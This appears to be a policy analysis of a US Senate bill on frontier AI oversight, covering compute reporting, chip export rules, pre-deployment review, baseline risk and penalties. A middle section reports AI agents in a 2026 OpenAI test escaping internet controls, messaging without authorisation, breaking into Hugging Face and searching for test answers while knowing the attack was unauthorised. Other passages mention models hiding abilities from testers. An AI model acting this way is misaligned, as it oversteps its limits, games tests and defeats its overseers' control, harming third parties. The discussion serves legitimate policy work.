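Owners of the largest sites would report only each facility's location and its owner's name, so the Office would not learn who was using the machines or what they were training. Because the threshold applies to machines in one place, a developer could also spread a training run over several linked sites that each fall below it, and none would have to be reported.

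The framework's duty to report large purchases and heavy use applied to American customers as well as foreign ones, so it would have given the overseer more information. The sponsors dropped it from the bill, along with the requirement that developers notify the overseer before training. If an American company rented enough computing power for a covered model and didn't tell the Office, neither the cloud provider nor the data centre's owner would have to. The bill would make the hardware easier to find, but the Office would still depend on developers to tell it what they were training.

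### Know-your-customer rules

Sellers of certain chips and computers, and cloud computing providers, would have to follow know-your-customer standards "when transacting with foreign persons". They would collect at least the customer's name, the internet address if there was one, where the customer would use the product, and who ultimately owned the business. They would keep this information, and look for and report customers or transactions that could pose national security risks. Banks have similar duties to guard against money laundering.

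The bill sets no minimum size for these transactions. The framework was concerned with large amounts of AI hardware, but the bill's definition of a cloud provider covers anyone offering basic processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. A shop in Portugal that rented a small server for its website would count as a foreign customer. The chip rules are similarly broad, because they include older export-control categories with no special connection to AI. The Office might have used its standards to ask less of small customers, but the minimum list of information would still apply to every foreign one.

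The rules would miss some of the customers they were meant to cover. The bill treats any company organised under American law as a United States person, even if foreigners own it. A Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Delaware and rent computing power through it, and these standards would not require the provider to ask who owned the subsidiary.

The privacy objection is that providers would build up files on large numbers of foreign customers, nearly all harmless, to find a few dangerous ones. Providers might also collect information on Americans, since they cannot know which customers are foreign without checking. Businesses would also have reason to worry about revealing where they run their computers and who owns them. Because providers would have to report transactions that "could" pose a risk, they might report too much to avoid a fine.

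The bill would require the standards to include privacy protections for personal and proprietary information, and the Office to set procedures for protecting sensitive information that companies sent to it. But it leaves the content of both to the Office. Providers would have to retain the data, but the bill does not specify for how long, which other agencies could see it, or whether a customer could correct a mistaken report. A limit on retention and an exemption for small customers would have addressed much of the objection with little loss of security.

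### Commerce's 2026 rule on rented computing

Almost two years after the bill died, the Commerce Department used its existing export powers to address part of the same problem. Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they apparently could rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against this practice, effective November 19, 2026.

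BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips when the exporter knows that an overseas data centre will use them to provide a "significant volume" of computing to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The ultimate-parent test would cover the kind of subsidiary that the bill's definition excludes. Data centres already providing such services have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

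A significant volume means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For 8-bit operations, that is 1.5 × 10^18 operations a second, about a 67th of the bill's threshold for data centres. A customer with that much capacity would need more than two years at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, so the rule covers much smaller users than those who could train a covered model. BIS also counts linked data centres together, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This addresses a gap in the bill, which requires machines to be in one place.

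Exporters must now keep records of how an overseas data centre checks its customers, and treat a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign. A data centre that later starts serving a restricted customer above the limit needs permission, even if it bought the chips for another purpose. In these respects, BIS went further than the sponsors, who would have required sellers to identify and report foreign customers but not to refuse them. But the rule is aimed at particular countries and at data centres abroad, so it does not give the government a general record of who is renting large amounts of computing power. A terrorist group operating through a company in a friendly country could also fall outside it.

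Its legal basis is also open to challenge. BIS had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority over remote access, apparently because it assumed it needed new legislation. BIS now says its rules have prohibited such rentals since 2023, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about earlier arrangements contestable. A statute would remove most of the doubt. By the end of November, members of both parties were trying to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban China's remote access to the most advanced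 chips, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

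## Checks before release: from a licence to a power to prohibit

In April 2024, the four senators' framework proposed requiring developers to get the government's permission before releasing a frontier model. By December, their bill had replaced this licence with a power to prohibit a release. The difference matters most when the government does nothing, because a developer that would have had to keep waiting under the framework could apparently go ahead under the bill.

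### The two designs compared

The senators' framework and the bill cover the same stages of a model's life cycle, but the bill leaves more of the work to developers.

| Stage | The framework, April 2024 | The bill, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Developer notifies the oversight body | No notice |
| Development | Developer builds in safeguards against four risks | Developer follows the Office's red-teaming standards for five risks and reports on this |
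| Security | Developer meets standards against leaks and theft | Developer meets standards for protecting the model's parameters and reports on this |
| Evaluation | Model undergoes an evaluation of its safeguards | Developer runs a test that the Office designed and sends in the results |
| Decision | Developer must obtain a licence | Developer notifies the Office, which may review the model within 90 days and may prohibit its release |
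| Extent of release | The licence's tier sets how widely the developer may share the model | No tiers |
| Challenge | No procedure | Explanation, re-review and appeal |

The framework did not specify who would carry out the evaluation. Under the bill, the Office would write a test and a standard rubric for marking it, and developers would run the test on their own models. Senator Hassan's office called it a "take-home test" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The test would mainly check whether a model's outputs raised any of the five risks, but the Office could also use it to examine the model's parameters and the types of data used to produce them.

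The duty to red-team a model would begin earlier. The Office's standards would apply throughout development and training, including when a developer selects and cleans its data. For example, a standard might require developers to remove detailed laboratory instructions for growing dangerous viruses from the data.

The security standards would protect the model's parameters, because anyone who copies the parameters can run the model without the developer's filters. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write these standards or adopt existing ones, in coordination with the National Security Agency and NIST. The bill gave the Office a year to issue its red-teaming standards and its test, but set no deadline for the security standards. It let the Office create ways to verify that developers had implemented the security standards. It had no matching provision for red-teaming,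 so the Office might have had to take developers' reports on trust.

Hassan's office also told the press that the bill would ensure "a presumption of approval". The phrase does not appear in the bill, though the procedure has a similar effect. The Under Secretary of Commerce who would run the Office "may" review a model after receiving notice, and "may" prohibit its release after finding insufficiently mitigated risks to national security. The Under Secretary could therefore decline to review a model, or find such risks and still allow the release. A developer that broke the red-teaming or security standards would face a fine, but the violation alone would not be grounds for prohibition. A legal presumption would go further by requiring the government to produce enough evidence to overcome it, whereas the bill sets no standard of evidence.

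The same press release described the evaluations as similar to those of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the model for one of the framework's four oversight options. That committee can examine a deal after the companies have completed it, and the president can order them to undo it. The Office, however, could start a review only after notice from someone "seeking to deploy" a model. The bill would give it no clear way to reopen a case if researchers discovered a danger after the model's release.

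### One model's path through the bill

If Congress had enacted the bill on January 1, 2025, the Secretary of Commerce would have had until June 30 to set up the Office, and the Office would have had until January 1, 2026, to issue its standards, test and regulations. In January 2026, an imaginary company, Alder, starts training a general-purpose model above the compute threshold. Alder doesn't have to tell the Office, but it has to follow the red-teaming standards, and the security standards if they exist by then.

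Training ends in April. Alder runs the government's test and finds that the model can give substantial help with chemical weapons, although its filters block most dangerous requests. On May 18 Alder sends the Office its notice and the results. The 90 days start when the Office accepts the notice on June 1. The bill doesn't limit how long acceptance may take, so the Office could gain time by treating a notice as incomplete.

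The Under Secretary decides to review the model. Her staff mark the results against the rubric, ask Alder for further materials and consult the Department of Energy. They have until August 29, and on August 28 they conclude that a user could get past the filters by rewording a request. The Under Secretary prohibits the release and notifies Alder on September 2. Notice within five days is a condition of the prohibition, so by September 3 she would apparently have lost the power to impose it. She must also explain the decision to Alder.

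Alder retrains the model, improves its filters and asks for a re-review. The Office receives the request on October 1. This time the Under Secretary has to conduct a review, give it priority and finish by December 29. She finishes that day, finding the risk still too high, and notifies Alder on December 30. On January 12, 2027, Alder appeals to the Secretary of Commerce, who has until April 12 to confirm or change the decision.

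Nearly eleven months have passed since Alder's first notice. The company could have appealed in September instead and had an answer by about December 1, but the Secretary would then have judged the model as it was before the improvements. The bill gives the Secretary no criteria for deciding an appeal. It also doesn't mention judicial review, though federal law generally lets companies challenge an agency's final decision in court.

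A model that raised no concerns might get through in days, but its developer could not be certain of that. The Under Secretary would have to report the outcome of any review she started, but would not have to announce a decision not to start one. A cautious company might therefore wait the full 90 days even if there was no review.

### Baseline risk

The results for Alder's model would depend heavily on what the Office compared it with. The bill requires the Office to set a level of baseline risk, which measures how able a person is to create one of the five threats "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model". The baseline therefore includes what a person could do with books, search engines and models below the compute threshold, but not with covered models, even those already on sale.

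The following invented figures for success at a harmless laboratory task, standing in for a step towards a weapon, show the effect.

| What people can use | Share who succeed |
|---|---|
| The internet alone | 10% |
| The internet and the best model below the threshold | 25% |
| The internet and a covered model already on sale | 40% |
| The internet and Alder's new covered model | 42% |

Under the bill's definition, the baseline is 25%, and Alder's model raises it by 17 percentage points. The increase is only two points when measured against what people can already buy, and 32 points when measured against the internet alone.

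The bill's definition leaves covered models out of the baseline, which would prevent risk from building up through small increases. If the Office instead compared each new model with the best one on sale, ten successive releases could add three percentage points each and raise the success rate from 10% to 40% without any of them looking dangerous. The definition would also stop Alder from arguing that its model is safe because a competitor's is almost as dangerous.

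However, the Office might then prohibit a model that hardly increases the danger. Suppose the covered model already available is a Chinese company's open-weight model, which anyone can download. Prohibiting Alder's model would do little to stop a terrorist, but the Office would still have to leave the Chinese model out of the baseline, since it is a covered model if Americans can use it.

The treatment of smaller models creates the opposite problem. As training becomes more efficient, models below the compute threshold will improve and raise the baseline. If the best of them reached a 40% success rate in this example, the measured increase from Alder's model would fall from 17 points to two, though the model had not changed. The Office could not review the smaller model and would have less reason to worry about the larger one. The sponsors were right to discount help that people can get elsewhere,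 but combining that discount with a fixed compute threshold would weaken the test over time.

The bill also refers only to "a person", without specifying how much that person knows. A model might be very useful to a novice but no help to a virologist, or it might help a trained chemist with biology. The Office would probably need several baselines.

According to a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research organisation, testers mostly rely on easy tests, such as questions about biology, because trials with a comparison group are slow and expensive. A model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to give useful advice, but a high score doesn't show that its advice would be useful. Most models above the bill's threshold would presumably score well, so the Office would often have to make a judgement without a conclusive test result.

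A low score can also mislead. The Carnegie primer warns that a model may reveal abilities only after testers change their instructions, train it further or give it more tools. Testers have to make a serious effort to find these abilities, and a company that wants to release its model has a reason not to. MIRI wanted outside audits and suggested that the oversight body could carry them out. The bill lets the Under Secretary request any additional materials she considers necessary, which might include access to the model. But her duty is to assess the developer's results, and the bill does not expressly let her run her own tests.

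### Whether a developer would have to wait

In the example, Alder waited for the Office to finish, though nothing in the bill expressly required it to. Section 8 would require a developer to conduct the evaluation, notify the Office and submit its findings. Section 9 would prohibit the release of a model that the Under Secretary "has" prohibited. On June 2, 2026, the Under Secretary had not prohibited anything, so Alder could have argued that it was free to release the model the day after the Office accepted its notice.

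The sponsors probably did not intend this. The bill calls the procedure a "pre-deployment review", and Hassan's office described a 90-day window for the Under Secretary to examine a model's safeguards. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that developers "would have to provide" the window. A court might infer a waiting period from the bill's overall purpose. But the bill makes it a crime to knowingly release a prohibited model, and courts are reluctant to read unstated duties into laws that carry prison sentences.

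Commerce could have closed much of the gap itself. Section 8 allows, but does not require, the Secretary to issue regulations that set timelines for the section's requirements, including the notice. A rule requiring notice to reach the Office at least 95 days before release would have left time for both the review and the notification of its result. Companies might have challenged the rule as a waiting period that Congress had not enacted, although it would have fit the section's wording quite closely.

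The missing clause matters most for open-weight models. If Alder published the model's parameters, other people would have copies and a later prohibition would come too late. If Alder instead offered the model through its own website, a later prohibition could probably still take effect, because continuing to provide access would itself count as deployment.

The sponsors could have required developers to wait before release without restoring the licence requirement. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they may proceed unless the authorities have asked for more information or gone to court. A similar clause in the bill would still have allowed release by default while guaranteeing the government time to act.

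### Models that never leave the company

The bill's review applies only when a developer gives outsiders access to a model. A company could therefore use a model internally for years, even to write software or develop other models, without submitting it to the government's test. The framework had the same limit, since it required a licence only before release.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions on a computer without a person directing each one.) According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could exploit security flaws, and had given them fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, exchanged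 messages without authorisation and searched other companies' computers for answers to the test. They obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but continued anyway.

A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the attack, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI announced its own involvement five days later. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew where the attack came from. Observers told him the attack was the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about.

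The bill's pre-deployment review would not have covered the research model. OpenAI had not given anyone outside the company access to it, so OpenAI would not have had to run the government's test or notify the Office, and the Office would have had no release to prohibit. The agents acted on outside computers, but the bill's definition of deployment concerns a developer's decision to share a model. A review of GPT-5.6 Sol before its public release would have concentrated on the version with safeguards and would not have governed how OpenAI used a less restricted version internally.

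Other parts of the bill would probably have applied. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and if it exceeded the compute threshold, OpenAI would have had to follow the red-teaming standards while developing it. Cyber risks are among the five risks the bill covers, so the Office could have required better isolation of agents or an investigation whenever one got online. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the managers who responded to a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several such warnings.

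Good standards might therefore have prevented the attack, but the bill does not guarantee that the Office would have written them. The same doubt applies to the security standards, which would protect a model's parameters and other sensitive information. Most such rules are designed to stop outside attackers. In 2024, MIRI had asked for standards that also treated the model itself as a possible source of attack, and had warned that the necessary systems would take a long time to build. The government could have fined OpenAI for breaking a standard or gone to court to make it comply, but it would have had no general power to order the company to stop using a dangerous model. It might not even have known about the model, since the bill did not require developers to give notice before training or to report accidents.

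The attack happened during the kind of testing that the bill would make compulsory. To measure cyber risks properly, developers have to test what a model can do without its safeguards, and more of these tests create more opportunities for an escape. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, had recommended in June 2024 that developers test advanced open-weight models in secure environments suited to the level of risk. The bill would have been safer with a similar rule for every covered model.

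Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models. To achieve this, Congress could require notice before training, secure conditions for tests, and another check before a company starts relying on a model for its daily work. Moving the review earlier would not be enough, because a developer has to run a model to test it.

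California and New York have taken a small step in this direction. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, their laws require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to consider their safeguards before using a model extensively. But neither law sets a minimum standard for those safeguards. Transformer also quotes a comment that the Hugging Face attack seemingly would not be a reportable incident under either law or a recent Illinois law.

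Stricter rules could make companies less open about accidents. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the University of Virginia's business school, said the worst outcome would be for companies to hide weaknesses for fear of punishment or a shutdown. He wanted rules that encouraged rapid disclosure. A law could encourage it by punishing late reports more heavily than the accidents themselves, but it would still need to provide some power to stop a company that reported a serious problem and carried on.

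### Objections to a licence

The White House has objected that compulsory reviews would slow American companies down. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for a security review before release. The original version gave the government 90 days, the same period as the bill. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, explains that the White House postponed the signing over fears for American competitiveness and that the final version allowed 30 days. Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* quotes a White House statement that oversight of all new models "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

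The sponsors had anticipated this objection. When they released the framework, Senator Jack Reed's office said that new rules should protect the country's competitive edge and avoid discouraging innovation. The changes the sponsors made by December partly served those aims. The framework set no time limit for licensing decisions, whereas the bill would limit each review to 90 days and let the Office skip it entirely. Haug Partners also doubts that developers competing for market share will pause for a voluntary review, which is an argument for a compulsory one. If every developer has to wait, none loses ground to a domestic competitor by cooperating, though a foreign company that stayed out of the American market would still gain some time.

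A second group of critics believes that licensing protects established companies. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) quotes the framework's line on open-source licences as an example of excessive caution. It argues that companies with closed models can comply more easily because they can monitor users and cut off access. Businesses and researchers would then depend on a few large firms for the best AI, a situation the commentary calls "digital feudalism".

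The senators wrote in their letter that new requirements should "not bar new entrants", and they repeated the point in the bill. The high compute threshold would exempt a start-up making modest models, but a new company trying to compete with OpenAI would have to pay for the same tests and security from a much smaller income. The bill would let NIST offer developers free advice and technical help, which might reduce the disadvantage a little. The commentary overstates the danger when it warns that proposals of this kind would make it a crime to download an open model. The bill would impose prison only for knowingly deploying a model that the Under Secretary had prohibited.

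*Governing AI R&D* (2025) supports restricting the release of dangerous models but warns that approval rules could face lawsuits under the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require the government's permission before someone can publish. Courts have not settled whether a model's parameters count as speech, but an open-weight developer would have the best chance of persuading a court that they do. The power to prohibit would be easier to defend than an open-ended licence, because the Under Secretary would have to find a risk to national security, explain it and meet a deadline. Its lack of an express route to the courts would be a weakness.

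### Open-weight models

The senators and open-source advocates disagreed more about who should make the final decision than about testing. AI Frontiers' commentary accepts that open-weight models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw. It would let the government require third-party evaluations before release and a written justification for the release. But it argues that the developer should be free to publish unless there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. It says open release would have real benefits, because outsiders could inspect models for hidden flaws, adapt them to local needs and run them without sending private data to a large company.

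Because safety training is so easy to undo, MIRI would judge an open-weight model as if it had none. The Carnegie primer reaches much the same conclusion through "if-then commitments", under which a developer adopts specified safeguards if a model has a specified dangerous ability. In its main example, once a model can guide an amateur through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain its parameters. This would rule out open release, but only for models with that ability. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the think tank CFG, proposes several levels of openness and would have developers open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can manage its risks.

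AI Frontiers' commentary argued in August 2025 that even the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages. If that was right, few models would have shown much increase over the bill's baseline, and the Office would have had little reason to prohibit them. The claim is now hard to defend, at least for cyberattacks. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI warned that open-source models would soon have abilities comparable to those of its own agents. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells closed models, but the attack is strong evidence that the abilities exist.

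The framework dealt with this problem better than the bill. Its licence would have had tiers, so that a low-risk model could be released as open source while a riskier one could be limited to vetted customers or restricted public use. The bill's definition of "deploy" expressly includes open-source release, but the Under Secretary can only allow or prohibit a model's deployment. She could not formally approve Alder's model for use on Alder's website while forbidding the company to publish the parameters.

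Developers might have recreated the tiers informally. After a prohibition, Alder could have asked for a re-review of a safer plan, in which it would keep the parameters private and filter every request. Publishing the parameters later would probably have required a new notice, because it would be a separate act of deployment. But the bill does not spell out either step, and a developer might claim that one evaluation covered every later form of release. The sponsors could have kept the tiers as conditions on a release without requiring a licence for every model.

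## The oversight office, its resources and its penalties

The senators' framework, which the U.S. Senate published with their letter, spent no more than three sentences on each of its four possible overseers.

### Four possible overseers

One option for the oversight office was a new interagency committee like the one that reviews foreign investment. It would bring together nuclear, disease and cyber specialists from different departments without moving them. But its members would have other jobs, and writing technical tests for AI is full-time work. A committee also spreads responsibility, and Romney had told the 2023 hearing that one person should be in charge.

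The Department of Commerce could draw on people who design tests at NIST, which develops methods of measurement, and people who enforce security rules at BIS, which already controls exports of sensitive technology. But the department exists largely to promote American business, so it would be policing an industry it was also supposed to help.

The senators cited the Department of Energy's supercomputers, national laboratories and long experience with classified information as reasons to put the oversight office there. The department would probably have been the best place to run secret tests, especially those concerning nuclear weapons. However, Stevens had asked the Senate to let the department build advanced AI itself, in which case it would have been judging its competitors' models.

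The last option was to create a new agency, because the risks "do not fit neatly within existing agency jurisdictions". A new agency could focus solely on these risks, but it would be the slowest option to set up and probably the hardest to get through Congress, since it would need its own lawyers, secure buildings and support staff before it could test anything.

### The Office in Commerce

The sponsors chose Commerce and borrowed something from the committee. Under the bill, as the U.S. Congress published it, the president would appoint an Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety, subject to Senate confirmation, to run the Office. She would coordinate with eight named agencies:

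- the Department of Energy and its National Nuclear Security Administration
- the Department of Homeland Security and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)
- the Department of Health and Human Services
- the National Security Agency (NSA)
- BIS and NIST, both already part of Commerce

Each agency would have to lend the Office at least one employee for at least a year. That guarantees only eight people, and the bill is unclear on whether an agency would have to replace an employee who returned after the year.

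The Under Secretary would consult whichever of the eight agencies she considered appropriate and then decide on each model herself, without a vote by the agencies. This would put one person clearly in charge of the Office, but it would also let her approve a model with biological risks without asking the health department.

The head of the office would need experience in national security but not in AI. The staff would have to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The list oddly omits chemistry, although chemical weapons are one of the five risks. The head could add chemists, and presumably would.

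The bill would let her hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil-service rules on appointment, pay and dismissal. AI companies pay far more than the government and hire faster, so this may be the most practical provision in the section. She could hire more people under the usual rules if she had the money.

The funding is harder to defend. The bill authorises $50 million, but Congress would have to pass a separate spending law before the Office received any of it, and the bill doesn't describe the sum as annual. If, for illustration, each employee cost $300,000 a year with overheads, 50 people would use up the $50 million in three years and four months, leaving nothing for computing, secure facilities or a laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices.

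### The deadlines

The sponsors counted the main deadlines from the day the bill became law, not from the day the Office opened.

| Latest day after enactment | What is due |
|---|---|
| 180 | Commerce establishes the Office |
| 360 | The Office sends Congress its organisation chart and mission statement |
| 365 | The Office issues know-your-customer standards, red-teaming standards, the evaluation and its rubrics, reporting procedures and regulations |
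| 545 | The Office reports on its activities and difficulties |
| 1,095 | The Office completes its first study of new risks |

The second and fourth rows assume that Commerce uses all 180 days to set up the Office. The Office would then have 185 days to write everything in the third row, and it could lawfully send Congress its organisation chart as late as five days before those rules are due.

Even 185 days is optimistic. The bill assigns nearly all this work to the Under Secretary, who must first be nominated and confirmed, and it does not provide for an acting head. Federal agencies normally have to publish a draft regulation, take public comments and respond to them before issuing the final version. The Office would also have to determine the baseline risk for five kinds of threat, on which the existing research is thin or contradictory.

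Delays at the Office would not hold up any releases. Developers would carry out the evaluation "pursuant to regulations", so they would have nothing to comply with until the regulations and the test existed. A company with a model nearly ready for release would therefore benefit from the delay.

The sponsors could have started the one-year period when the Under Secretary took office, or phased the work so that the biological and cyber tests came first. Either change would have delayed the full system but made it more likely to work.

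### A caseload from 2026

Once its rules were in place, the Office would have had to keep up with developers' releases. Anthropic made five between June and September 2026, according to its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* and press reports of the later launches. For each release, the table shows the last date the Office could have accepted a notice and still had its full 90 days before the launch.

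| Release | Model | Notice accepted by |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | March 11 |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | April 25 |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | June 3 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | June 24 |
| September 28 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 30 |

From June 30 to July 23, four of these reviews would have been open at once. The average over the full 201 days would have been about 2.2. If five other developers had released models at the same pace, the Office would have had an average of about 13 reviews open at a time, while also supervising data centres, chip sellers and cloud companies. These figures count the June release as one case, though its two models might have needed separate notices.

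Nobody outside Anthropic knows which of these models exceeded 10^26 training operations, so the true number of cases could have been lower. The bill also leaves unclear whether an updated version of a covered model needs a new review.

The Under Secretary could reduce the Office's workload by declining to review minor updates, but would have to be careful, because a small change in version number can come with a large change in ability. Opus 5.5 followed Opus 5 by only 60 days. If the Office had begun a full review of Opus 5 on the day of its release, Anthropic would have released Opus 5.5 a month before the review deadline.

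Reviews this frequent would also have changed what developers did. A company can't submit a model for evaluation until the model is nearly finished, and Anthropic probably hadn't finished all three of its September models by the end of June. It would have had to release them later, combine several updates into one, or go ahead without waiting and argue that the bill allowed it. With 50 specialists and no extra money, the Office would probably have read developers' own results and asked for more only when something looked wrong.

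### Fines, prison and court orders

The bill provides three means of enforcement. The Under Secretary "shall" fine anyone who breaks the law or its regulations up to $1 million a day. Anyone who knowingly deploys a prohibited model faces up to 10 years in prison. The Attorney General may also ask a federal court for "appropriate relief", which would include an order to stop a release or hand over test results.

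The fine has a ceiling but no minimum, so a lenient Under Secretary could make it trivial. The larger problem is how quickly the companies' revenue has outgrown the ceiling. OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning a recent month's or quarter's income stated as a yearly rate, was $6 billion for 2024, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). By late September 2026 it was near $70 billion, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to one source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*.

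| Company and date | Revenue per day | Maximum fine as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $16 million | 6.1% |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | $178 million | 0.56% |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | $192 million | 0.52% |

These figures are revenues, not profits, and those for 2026 are unconfirmed, but no plausible correction would make the fine large again. Suppose a new model would earn its developer an extra $5 million a day. Waiting 90 days for a review would cost the developer $450 million in sales, while ignoring the rules for the same period would cost it at most $90 million in fines. The fines could be higher if the Under Secretary could fine the company separately for each provision it broke, but the bill is unclear on whether that is allowed.

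The same maximum daily fine would apply to a small firm that had fine-tuned a covered model, and might bankrupt it within a week. A fine based on revenue would suit both large and small firms. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models. For a company with Anthropic's reported revenue, the maximum would be nearly $2 billion, which is more than the bill's maximum daily fine would add up to over five years.

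Unlike a fine, a prison sentence can't be passed on to the company, and few chief executives would risk 10 years in prison to launch a product a few months early. Under general federal sentencing law, a court can also fine a convicted company up to twice its gain from the crime, which could be far more than $1 million a day.

The sponsors seem to have overlooked a gap in the prison penalty. A review can begin only after the developer sends notice. A developer that never sent notice would be breaking the law, but its model could not become a prohibited one, so nobody would go to prison for releasing it. A company that expected to fail the test would therefore face a lighter penalty for avoiding the Office than for cooperating and then defying it. Congress could have closed the gap by making it a crime to knowingly release a covered model without notice.

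In such a case the Attorney General's lawsuit would matter most. In an emergency, a judge can issue an order within days and fine a company heavily for disobeying it. That would probably deter an established American developer, though a foreign company with no American assets might ignore it. The Office could not bring the case itself, so if the Attorney General, whom the president appoints, chose not to sue, a large developer would face little penalty beyond the daily fine.

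### What became of the AI Safety Institute

The bill's sponsors assumed that the government would keep a separate group of AI testers. *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (2024), from King's office, lists working with the AI Safety Institute among the Office's tasks. The Biden administration had created the institute within NIST, but the sponsors did not establish it in law or authorise any money for it, so any later administration could change it.

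The Trump administration renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name follows a September 2026 order that told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as described in Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

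The administration hired a director for the center in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. In early November the center still had no permanent leader. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. On those figures, the bill's entire authorisation would not have covered the British institute's budget for one year.

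CAISSI has access to the main developers. In May it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It also works with outside firms on new tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October Scale AI published DualChem, a set of tests meant to help agencies judge models' risks in chemistry. These tests are useful because the senators had little evidence in this area.

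The center has stopped publishing its testing reports, so outsiders can no longer judge how good its testing is. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. The Associated Press quoted Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, as saying there was still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act. A test designed on the bill's schedule, by January 2026 at the earliest, would have needed rewriting almost immediately.

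Control of the center has been moving out of Commerce. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the center. Some people think the move could bring the center more influence and money, while critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings the industry disliked.

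Commerce does not run the government's main testing programme. Under Trump's June order on voluntary reviews, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the procedure in consultation with Commerce and other offices, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The order focuses on cyber abilities. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said it was meant for models that represent a "meaningful step-change" in those abilities, not for routine updates, as CyberScoop reported in *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. An official said in August that the procedure was ready, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

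On the day of the June order, OpenAI went further and called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models by the center, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Later that month, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

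A statute like S. 5616 would have given the testers some protection, because a president could not have cancelled the Office's duties by order. The Office would also have had to tell Congress each year how many reviews it had conducted and how they ended. The bill would have done less to protect the Office's independence, because the president would still have chosen the Under Secretary and could probably have dismissed her. She also would not have been required to conduct any reviews.

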